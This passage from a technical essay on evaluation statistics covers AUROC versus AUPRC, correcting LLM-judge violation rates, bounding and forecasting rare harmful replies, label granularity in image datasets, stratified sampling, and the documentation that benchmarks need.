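They also showed how the two areas differ. Let t be the score of a violation, FPR(t) the false positive rate with the threshold at t, and P(t) the share of all replies that score above t. Averaging over all violations gives

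AUROC = 1 − mean of FPR(t)

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − x) · mean of FPR(t) / P(t)

Dividing by P(t) gives more weight to false positives at high thresholds, where the classifier flags few replies. For example, say a classifier ranks six replies from most to least suspicious, and two of them are violations (V).

| Ranking | AUROC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| ok, V, ok, ok, ok, V | 0.375 | 0.42 |
| V, ok, ok, ok, ok, V (top pair corrected) | 0.50 | 0.67 |
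| ok, V, ok, ok, V, ok (bottom pair corrected) | 0.50 | 0.45 |

Either correction adds 0.125 to AUROC. Average precision rises by 0.25 when the correction is at the top and by only 0.03 when it is at the bottom. Class imbalance therefore does not determine which of the two areas to use. McDermott and colleagues recommend AUPRC when false alarms are much worse than misses, as when a laboratory can test only a few promising molecules. They recommend AUROC when misses have serious consequences or when nobody knows yet how people will use the classifier.

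McDermott and colleagues also object that AUPRC can favor groups where positives are more common. In a simulation where positives made up 5% of one group and 1% of the other, selecting changes by AUPRC mostly improved the ranking within the 5% group. In one version, the ranking within the 1% group got worse. The effect was weaker on four real datasets, with mixed results where the groups' prevalences were similar. They didn't test safety classifiers, but the same could happen with risk categories, since some kinds of violation are much more common than others.

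Van Calster and colleagues also reject the claim that AUROC is misleading under imbalance, but add that no value of AUROC shows that a model is useful. For a safety classifier on heavy traffic, AUROC and the area under the precision-recall curve may both cover too wide a range of thresholds. If the classifier must keep its false positive rate below 0.1%, the usable part of the ROC curve contributes at most 0.001 to AUROC. Two classifiers with almost the same AUROC can catch very different shares of violations in that range, so it is better to compare their sensitivities directly at that false positive rate.

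### How a judge distorts violation rates

When researchers compare chatbots, they usually report the share of replies that a judge flagged. Collot and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, write this measured rate as

y = TPR·x + FPR·(1 − x)

With the error rates above, a model that breaks the rules in 1% of replies has a measured violation rate of 5.85%, and one that breaks them in 2% has a measured rate of 6.7%. The second model breaks the rules twice as often, but its measured rate is only about 15% higher.

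If the true rates of two models differ by Δx, the measured rates differ by

Δy = (TPR − FPR) · Δx

The factor TPR − FPR is Youden's J, which equals sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. Balanced accuracy is (J + 1)/2, so it ranks judges in the same order as J. Collot and colleagues conclude that developers should choose judges by balanced accuracy.

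They illustrate this with two judges and 1,000 labelled replies, of which 83 (8.3%) were violations:

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Violations flagged, out of 83 | 63 | 47 |
| Acceptable replies flagged, out of 917 | 133 | 69 |
| Precision | 32% | 41% |
| Accuracy | 84.7% | 89.5% |
| F1 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Balanced accuracy | 80.7% | 74.6% |
| J | 0.61 | 0.49 |

Accuracy and F1 favour judge B, and balanced accuracy favours judge A. (A judge that never flagged anything would beat both on accuracy, with 91.7%.)

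Collot and colleagues then simulated 100,000 scenarios, each with three judges with random error rates and five models with true violation rates between 1% and 50%. The best judge was the one that put the most pairs of models in the right order. Choosing by balanced accuracy on a labelled set picked that judge in 75.2% of scenarios, compared with 70.7% for macro-averaged F1, 67.5% for accuracy and 61.7% for F1. When balanced accuracy picked the wrong judge, that judge put an average of 3.3 percentage points fewer pairs in the right order than the best judge did. This was the smallest loss for any of the metrics, and the loss for F1 was 9.4 points. When violations became very rare in the labelled set, the loss from choosing by accuracy more than doubled, while the loss from choosing by balanced accuracy rose only slightly.

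### Does J pick the better judge?

J measures how much of the true difference between two models remains in the measured rates, but it doesn't account for sampling noise. If a judge has a J above zero and the same error rates on every model, only noise can make it rank two models in the wrong order, and with unlimited replies it would rank them correctly.

For two models with similar violation rates and n replies each, the standard error of the measured difference is about √(2y(1 − y)/n). The size of the difference relative to this noise is therefore proportional to

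J / √(y(1 − y))

Collot and colleagues don't calculate this ratio. The table works it out from their counts, for judges A and B above and for a second pair in their paper. In the second pair, judge C flags 25% of violations and 2.5% of acceptable replies, while judge D flags 20% of violations and makes no false alarms. (The letters C and D are new here.)

| Judges | Prevalence | Ratio for each | Better by J | Better by the ratio |
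|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 8.3% | 1.55 and 1.53 | A | A, barely |
| A and B | 1% | 1.71 and 1.81 | A | B |
| C and D | 20% | 0.88 and 1.02 | C | D |

At 8.3% prevalence, A's large lead in J gives it almost no advantage, because its extra false alarms also add noise. B would need only about 2% more replies than A to detect the same difference. The two judges tie at a prevalence of about 7%, and at 1% A would need 11% more replies than B. In the second pair, Collot and colleagues present C as the better judge, but C would need 34% more replies than D at the prevalence of the labelled set.

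False alarms matter even more when violations are rarer. At 0.1% prevalence, a strict judge with 60% sensitivity and a 1% false positive rate would need fewer than half as many replies as a judge with 90% sensitivity and a 5% false positive rate, although the strict judge has lower balanced accuracy (79.5% against 92.5%).

The ratio equals MCC divided by √(x(1 − x)), so at any given prevalence it ranks judges in the same order as MCC. A developer who knows roughly how common violations will be can therefore compare judges by their MCC at that prevalence. The developer has to calculate this MCC from each judge's TPR and FPR, because MCC on a labelled set with a different share of violations may rank the judges differently.

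The simulation doesn't contradict this. Its judges had sensitivities and false positive rates drawn evenly from 0 to 1, so about half of them flagged a larger share of acceptable replies than of violations. Balanced accuracy is very good at rejecting such judges, while F1 can reward a judge that flags nearly everything. But developers rarely have to choose between a decent judge and one that is worse than guessing. The simulated models also broke the rules in about 25% of replies on average, far above the rates at which false alarms cause most of the noise.

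The J values in the first pair are also somewhat uncertain. With only 83 violations, the 0.12 gap between A and B has a standard error of about 0.07 if the judges' errors are independent, so A's lead may be partly luck.

#### Choosing a filter

Neither J nor the ratio is suitable for choosing a classifier that blocks replies. Van Calster and colleagues object to setting thresholds by J because that treats sensitivity and specificity as equally important, which they almost never are in medicine. They recommend net benefit, which subtracts the weighted share of false positives from the share of true positives:

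net benefit = TP/n − w · FP/n

Here n is the number of items, and w is the harm of one false alarm relative to the benefit of one correct flag. In one of their examples, surgeons accept up to nine unnecessary major operations for each cancer correctly treated, so w is 1/9.

On the 1,000 labelled replies, judge A catches 16 more violations than B and raises 64 more false alarms. A is the better filter if w, the harm of a false alarm relative to a missed violation, is below 1/4. If violations made up only 1% of replies, w would have to be below about 1/36. A company could reasonably choose A for questions about weapons and B for mild profanity.

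### Correcting a measured rate

If a judge's error rates are known, solving the formula for x gives the true rate:

x = (y − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

With a measured rate of 5.85% and the error rates from the first example, x = (0.0585 − 0.05) / 0.85 = 0.01, or 1%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this correction to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on estimating prevalence from screening tests.

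In practice, researchers have to estimate the error rates from replies that people have labelled. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. With n replies from the model, m₁ labelled violations and m₀ labelled acceptable replies, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[ y(1 − y)/n + (1 − x)² · FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + x² · TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁ ] / J²

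The square root of the first term, divided by J, is the sampling noise from the comparison of judges. When violations are rare, the second term is usually the largest. With 10,000 replies, 500 labelled violations and 500 labelled acceptable replies, a corrected rate of 1% has a margin of error of about 2.3 percentage points, and 94% of the variance comes from uncertainty about the false positive rate.

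Lee and colleagues therefore choose the mix of labelled replies to suit the judge and the measured rate. In this example, their rule gives about 11 acceptable replies per violation. With the same 1,000 labels, that mix reduces the margin to 1.7 points, which is still too wide to distinguish a rate of 1% from zero.

#### When hand labels work better

If people labelled 1,000 randomly chosen replies without using the judge, the margin of error would be only about 0.6 percentage points. Lee and colleagues worked out when a corrected judge beats this method, assuming the judge can label unlimited replies. For a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity, their condition implies that both must exceed 99% if the true rate is 1%, but only about 85% if it is 50%.

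None of the seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two replies, met the condition. One judge met it on another benchmark, AlpacaEval. These tests compared the quality of replies, where the rates are much closer to 50% than violation rates are.

Another method, PPI++, starts from the hand-labelled rate and uses the judge only to adjust it. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, writes it as

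estimate = labelled rate + λ · (judge's rate on all replies − judge's rate on the labelled ones)

The factor λ shrinks towards zero when the judge is poor, so the estimate relies more on the human labels. With the best λ and unlimited replies for the judge to score, the variance of the estimate is 1 − MCC² times the variance from human labels alone. By this calculation, each human label combined with the judge from the first example is worth 3.6 human labels alone at 50% prevalence, but only about 1.15 at 1%.

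#### Judges that treat models differently

Corrections can also make a comparison worse if evaluators estimate a judge's error rates once and reuse them for every model to avoid the expense of labelling each model's replies. Suppose two models both break the rules in 1% of replies, but the judge has a false positive rate of 5% on one and 6% on the other. Correcting both with the 5% rate gives 1% for the first model and 2.2% for the second, so the second looks more than twice as bad. Collot and colleagues also assume stable error rates, and they warn that judges may favour replies from their own model family.

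Fiedler found a severe case in biology questions from MMLU-Pro, where two judges decided whether answers were correct. Gemma 3 12B was truly 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. These are the estimated differences with Mistral Large as the judge:

| Method | Gemma 3 minus Qwen 2.5 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | – |
| Judge's raw scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
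| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ with separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. The correction divides by J, so correcting with shared error rates more than doubled an already large error. PPI++ got the sign of the difference right but overestimated its size, and its interval missed the true value. In mathematics, where J was higher and differed less between the models, PPI++ came much closer.

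Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between them, with confidence intervals. A safety benchmark that ranks models by a judge's flags would need the same check, but estimating each model's J well takes many labels when violations are rare.

### Violations too rare to observe

As with SORRY-Bench's ten requests per class, a test of n independent replies that finds no violations only sets an upper limit p on the true rate. At the one-sided 95% level,

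(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

If a large number of replies, n, contains no violations, the 95% upper confidence limit on the violation rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. After 10,000 clean replies, the limit is 0.03%. If the model writes ten million replies a day, a rate of 0.03% would mean 3,000 violations a day. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million clean replies.

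A judge that misses violations raises the upper limit on the violation rate. If people check every flag and find only false alarms, that limit is 3/(n · TPR), where n is the number of replies and TPR is the judge's sensitivity. With 1,000 replies and a sensitivity of 90%, it is 0.33%. The replies also have to resemble those in real use, because a thousand clean answers to polite questions are weak evidence of how the model responds to hostile ones.

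In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to learn more from tests without failures. A query that produces an acceptable reply once might still produce a harmful one if the model answered it many times. They call the chance that any one reply is harmful the query's elicitation probability. If 10,000 queries each have an elicitation probability of one in 10,000 and the model answers each once, there is a 63% chance of at least one harmful reply, but a test with 100 of these queries would probably find none.

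Elicitation probabilities vary greatly between queries, and much of the risk comes from the few highest. Jones and colleagues found that these tend to grow with the number of queries, and that each tenfold increase in queries multiplies the logarithm of the highest probability by roughly the same factor. For example, suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a probability of one in a million, and the riskiest of 1,000 has one in 10,000. The base-10 logarithm has gone from −6 to −4, a factor of two thirds. The forecast for 10,000 queries is then −2.67, or 0.2%, and for 100,000 it is −1.78, or 1.7%.

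The researchers fitted this trend to the ten highest probabilities in sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and used it to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. In tests of dangerous chemical and biological requests, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, while a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the queries was too low in 72%. A factor of ten is a wide margin, but 3/n gives only an upper limit on the true rate, not an estimate of it.

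These forecasts are less certain for real deployments. They are based on ten queries at the extreme end of the data, and they assume the test queries come from the same distribution as later ones. Users who change their approach after a refusal break that assumption. Most of the experiments used the probability of particular words or sentences as a stand-in for harmful replies, and the models were from 2024.

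Forecasts of this kind estimate how likely a failure is, but developers may also want examples to study. If a failure occurs with probability p per reply, ordinary sampling needs 1/p replies on average to produce one. In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) tested methods that build a modified sampler in which the rare behaviour is common. To learn what the original model's rare replies looked like, they collected 50 million replies to each of 20 prompts from a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, and searched them for simple features such as profanity or a Chinese character.

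No method closely reproduced the original model's rare replies using few model runs. Methods without training stopped improving after about 100,000 runs, when their samples were still unlike those replies. Fine-tuning on genuine examples gave better results after about a million runs, but most of those runs were used to find the examples by ordinary sampling. Samples from a method that uses few runs can show that a violation is possible, but they may not represent the form it usually takes.

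## How the three choices affect one another when a test set is built

Builders with a fixed budget can't choose the labels, the minimum size and the class frequencies one at a time, because each choice affects the others. Suppose they can afford 1,000 labelled items. With 10 equally common classes, each class gets 100 items. If a model is right on half of them, the 95% margin of error for that class is about 10 percentage points. With 100 equally common classes, each gets 10 items and the margin is about 31 points. A 10-point margin would then require 10,000 items. The margin for overall accuracy stays at about 3 points if the model still gets half the items right, so finer labels reduce precision only in the results for single classes.

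Finer labels are also harder to apply. In *Marginal utility, matrix factorization, and the Key-Value (KV) cache* (2026), three people independently sorted the same 50 documents into broad and narrow classes. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (1 is perfect and 0 is chance level), was 0.93 for the broad classes and 0.64 for the narrow ones. All three chose the same narrow class for only 27 documents. Splitting a class can therefore make more labels doubtful, as well as leaving fewer items in each part.

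### Balanced species, unbalanced orders

Merging classes has the opposite effect on their size, but it can upset the balance between them. Cole, Wilber and colleagues (2022), in *On Label Granularity and Object Localization*, built iNatLoc500 from iNaturalist photographs of 500 animal species. These are the numbers of training photographs per class at each level of the biological classification:

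| Level | Classes | Smallest class | Largest class | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species | 500 | 149 | 307 | 2.1 |
| Genus | 317 | 149 | 3,575 | 24.0 |
| Family | 184 | 149 | 7,113 | 47.7 |
| Order | 61 | 149 | 23,947 | 160.7 |
| Class | 18 | 265 | 29,741 | 112.2 |
| Phylum | 5 | 1,345 | 93,576 | 69.6 |

The ratio is highest at the order level, where the smallest order still contains only one species, and falls when such species are merged into larger groups.

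The test set has 25 photographs per species, so merging species into phyla unbalances it in much the same way. One phylum has about two thirds of the photographs and another has about 1%. If a researcher averaged the five phyla's scores equally, each phylum would make up 20% of the overall score, and a photograph from the smallest phylum would count about 70 times as much as one from the largest. Anyone who merges labels therefore has to decide again how to average the results.

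Uneven label trees also cause problems here, because moving up one level broadens some labels much more than others. In OpenImages30k, a dataset of everyday objects that Cole and colleagues discuss, the parent of "limousine" is "car", but the parent of "bicycle wheel" is "entity".

Cole and colleagues used iNatLoc500 to study how the granularity of training labels affects methods that learn to locate an animal from class labels alone and use example boxes only to tune their settings. They kept the test boxes the same throughout. When the standard method trained on orders instead of species, its localization score rose from 60.2 to 65.4, whereas the best of the five other methods scored 60.7 with species labels. With phyla, the standard method's score fell back to 60.3, although the classifier's accuracy kept rising. Unequal class sizes probably don't explain the improvement, because training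 on 50 photographs per family, 9,200 in all, matched the result from all 138,000 photographs with species labels.

### From the most common class to the rarest

Wang (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in a Public Grape Disease Dataset*, examined 3,288 photographs with 11,995 boxes around signs of six grape diseases. For five of the diseases, annotators drew boxes around single lesions or patches. For mosaic virus, which discolours the whole leaf, they mostly drew boxes around entire leaves. The AP figures are for a small detector, YOLO11n:

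| Disease | Boxes | Median box, as a share of the image | AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black rot | 4,237 | 0.57% | 56.7 |
| Powdery mildew | 2,329 | 2.01% | 37.1 |
| Downy mildew | 1,740 | 2.39% | 49.6 |
| Botrytis | 1,553 | 8.12% | 34.5 |
| Ulcer disease | 1,543 | 3.29% | 55.5 |
| Mosaic virus | 593 | 43.16% | 76.1 |

The median box for mosaic virus is 15.2 times as large as that of a typical class (the median of the six values in the table).

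A minimum box size of 1.2% of the image would remove about 90% of the black rot boxes, leaving about 420. It would remove fewer than a tenth of the mosaic virus boxes, leaving at least 530. Black rot would go from the most common disease in the dataset to the rarest.

Changing what annotators draw a box around can have a similar effect. Wang replaced all the black rot boxes in each photograph with a single box enclosing them, as an annotator working leaf by leaf might have drawn it. This reduced the class from 4,237 boxes to 476, cut its share of all annotations from 35% to 6%, and raised its median box size from 0.57% of the image to 40%. A detector trained and tested on the same photographs with the new boxes had an AP of 85.5 for black rot, compared with 56.7 with the original boxes.

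### False alarms in the grape dataset

Mosaic virus has the fewest boxes and the highest AP, which made Wang suspect that the detector had learned a shortcut from the unusual boxes instead of learning the symptoms. To test this, Wang ran the detector on 5,156 photographs of cassava, maize and tomato plants, which can't show a grape disease. The detector reported a grape disease in 72% of them. Mosaic virus accounted for 66% of the 12,221 false alarms, 13 times its share of the training annotations. This problem was not visible in the high AP on the ordinary test set.

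Wang then changed the training boxes and retrained the detector. These are the false alarms on the other crops, counted at a lower image resolution:

| Change to the training data | Mosaic virus | All diseases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5,379 | 9,176 |
| Mosaic virus boxes cut to a quarter of their area | 1,805 | 5,971 |
| Mosaic virus removed | 0 | 7,056 |
| Botrytis boxes cut to a quarter of their area | about 3,000 | 3,956 |
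| Black rot boxes merged into one per photograph | 3,718 | 7,432 |

Making the mosaic virus boxes smaller removed two thirds of that disease's false alarms. But when Wang made the black rot boxes about as large and as rare as the mosaic virus boxes, black rot caused no false alarms. Wang therefore calls uneven granularity a modulator of the shortcut, not its cause. It can strengthen or weaken a tendency the detector already has, but it doesn't determine which disease the detector reports for unfamiliar photographs. Wang suggests, but hasn't tested, that the detector reports the disease whose training photographs look most like the unfamiliar ones.

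Even the claim about strength needs some caution. Shrinking the botrytis boxes also reduced false alarms for mosaic virus by 44%, so the effect isn't confined to the class whose boxes change. Wang also trained each altered version only once, on a single dataset.

The experiment also shows that a detector can score poorly when training and test boxes follow different rules. The original detector had an AP of zero for mosaic virus when Wang scored it against the smaller boxes, because a box and its central quarter have an IoU of only 0.25.

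Wang recommends comparing the median box sizes of the classes before training, which requires only the annotation file. This is a sensible check, though a large difference doesn't always indicate a mistake, because some objects are bigger than others, as buses are bigger than balls.

### An order for the decisions

Because the choices depend on one another, it helps to start with the claim that the score must support. Suppose a company wants to know what share of its users' wildlife photographs an app labels correctly, and how well the app recognises snakes, which appear in 1% of the photographs. Estimating the overall share requires a test set that represents what users photograph, while measuring how well the app recognises snakes requires a reasonable number of snakes.

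The company should next choose the labels and the minimum animal size, since both affect how common each class is. If it later splits "snake" into 20 species, a test set with 100 snakes will have an average of five per class. If it excludes animals under 30 pixels tall, the score will no longer cover users' most distant sightings, and the 1% may change too.

Quality checks can narrow the population further. For iNatLoc500, Cole and colleagues removed photographs with boxes under 32 pixels wide or high, because annotators make more mistakes on very small boxes. They then reviewed about 65,000 photographs by hand and kept 51%. They warn that the cleaned validation and test photographs probably differ somewhat from the training photographs.

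Once the classes are fixed, the company can use stratified sampling, which means dividing the photographs into groups and drawing a random sample from each. This lets it include extra photographs of snakes, much as LVIS's cap on frequent classes saves annotators' time for rarer ones. Since nobody knows which photographs show snakes until someone has labelled them, the company could first sort them with a rough classifier. The classifier's mistakes wouldn't bias the overall result, provided that each photograph gets the weight of the group it was drawn from, whatever it turns out to show.

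The last step is to weight the groups by their share of the population. For a safety test, the weights might also have to reflect how harmful each kind of failure is.

### The cost of extra rare items

Let W_h be group h's share of the population, n_h the number of items sampled from it, and s_h the model's accuracy on them. The stratified estimate of overall accuracy is

S = Σ W_h · s_h

This is the weighted sum from the first section, with weights that someone has chosen on purpose. *Classifier Risk Estimation under Limited Labeling Resources* (2016) derives its variance. When each group is much larger than the sample from it, the variance is approximately

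Var(S) = Σ W_h² · s_h(1 − s_h) / n_h

The company can also use the same estimate to weight each item. If it has a million photographs, 10,000 of which show snakes, and samples 500 of the snake photographs, each sampled photograph represents 20. If it samples 500 of the other photographs, each represents 1,980.

Suppose the app is right on 60% of snakes and 90% of everything else. Its true overall accuracy is 0.01 × 60 + 0.99 × 90 = 89.7%. On a test set that is half snakes, its unweighted accuracy would be 75%. The weights restore the estimate to 89.7% on average, but they don't restore its precision:

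| Snakes among 1,000 photographs | Margin for snakes | Margin for overall accuracy | Random photographs with the same overall precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 points | 1.9 points | about 1,010 |
| 100 | 9.6 points | 1.9 points | about 940 |
| 500 | 4.3 points | 2.6 points | about 520 |

The company loses very little information about overall accuracy if it raises the number of snake photographs from 10 to 100. With 500, it loses almost half, because only 500 photographs are left to represent the other 99% of the population.

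Adding extra rare items to a test set can do more harm when the goal is to estimate precision. The safety classifier from the previous section would raise 25 false alarms on a test set of 500 violations and 500 acceptable replies. To estimate its precision at 1% prevalence, each false alarm must count 99 times as much as a correct flag. The estimate is again 15%, but uncertainty in the false positive rate alone gives a range of about 12% to 23%.

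### Choosing how many items each group gets

Neyman allocation gives the most precise overall estimate by making n_h proportional to W_h · √(s_h(1 − s_h)). Groups get more items if they are large or if the model's results on them vary a lot. For the wildlife app, this means only 16 snakes in a sample of 1,000 photographs. If the app were right on 99.99% of the other photographs, about a third of the sample should be snakes, because nearly all the failures would be on photographs of snakes.

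However, s_h is unknown before the test. *ReLE* (2026), a benchmark for Chinese language models, first tests each model on 5% of the items in every group and uses the results to allocate the rest. But a small pilot can miss rare failures. If a model fails on 2% of a group's items, there is a 36% chance that 50 pilot items include no failures, and the formula would then assign no more items to that group. Allocating items separately for each model also makes comparisons between models noisier, because they answer partly different questions.

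Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*, measured how much stratified sampling reduces the number of labels needed. They divided photographs into ten groups by how likely an image-text model seemed to be right. For the same precision, they needed about a tenth as many labels on CIFAR-10, a fifth as many on a dataset of cars, and no fewer on a third dataset. The reduction depends on how well the groups separate right answers from wrong ones, which is why grouping by snakes and non-snakes hardly improves overall precision in the example above.

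Fogliato and colleagues recommend sampling each group in proportion to its size by default, because this was never less precise than simple random sampling. Neyman allocation was sometimes less precise when it relied on poor estimates of the model's accuracy. Proportional sampling works well for an overall score, but a 1% class would still get only 1% of the labels, so anyone who needs a separate result for that class has to oversample it.

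### What the documentation must include

Other researchers can apply their own weights or merge classes only if the builders publish the necessary details:

| What to report | What it is needed for |
|---|---|
| The intended claim, the population and anything excluded | judging where the score applies |
| The definition of each label, its parent class and the rule for items that fit several labels | merging or splitting classes |
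| Who labelled the items, how they trained, how often they agreed and how they settled disagreements | estimating label errors |
| The minimum size and its unit, the treatment of smaller items, and the number each class lost | checking which classes the limit affects |
| The number of items per group in the population and in the test set, and the sampling method | calculating weights |
| Which items share a source | calculating clustered standard errors |
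| The scoring code, its version and its averaging rule | reproducing the score |
| Each model's result on every item | reweighting scores and comparing models |

The version of the scoring code can change the score even if the metric's name stays the same. Wang scored one detector with two programs at an IoU threshold of 0.5 and got APs of 84.5 and 83.6. The five detectors in Wang's main comparison differed by only 1.5 points. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (2026), a catalogue of safety benchmarks, likewise found that the same familiar metric name is often used for different definitions, judges and averaging rules.

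*EgoIntent* (2026), a benchmark about people's intentions in videos, shows that detailed documentation is feasible. To audit the labels, the researchers sampled 756 of the 3,014 items by event and duration. They published the random seed, the number of items from each scene, and checksums that reveal any later change to the sample.

Such care is uncommon in the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed. Only 17.1% used random or stratified sampling. Another 12.3% relied entirely on data that happened to be available, and 27.0% did so in part. Although 78.2% defined what they were meant to measure, 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. These percentages are approximate because reviewers who coded the same papers agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.52). The papers date from 2018 to 2024, so practice may have improved since.

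*Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,667 labelling tasks in 1,603 language-processing papers from 2018 to 2025. The papers frequently reported how many items were labelled and how annotators were recruited. They often left out how annotators were trained, how well they agreed and how disagreements were resolved, especially when people were evaluating models. Reporting improved over the period but remained uneven. A language model extracted these details from the papers, and it agreed with the researchers' final labels about as well as two people agreed with each other.

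Recent guidelines call for much of the missing information. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) recommends that researchers justify how they sampled a benchmark's problems and discuss the consequences if the sample wasn't random. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) recommends that builders of safety benchmarks also report which risks they left out and how they assume people will use the model.
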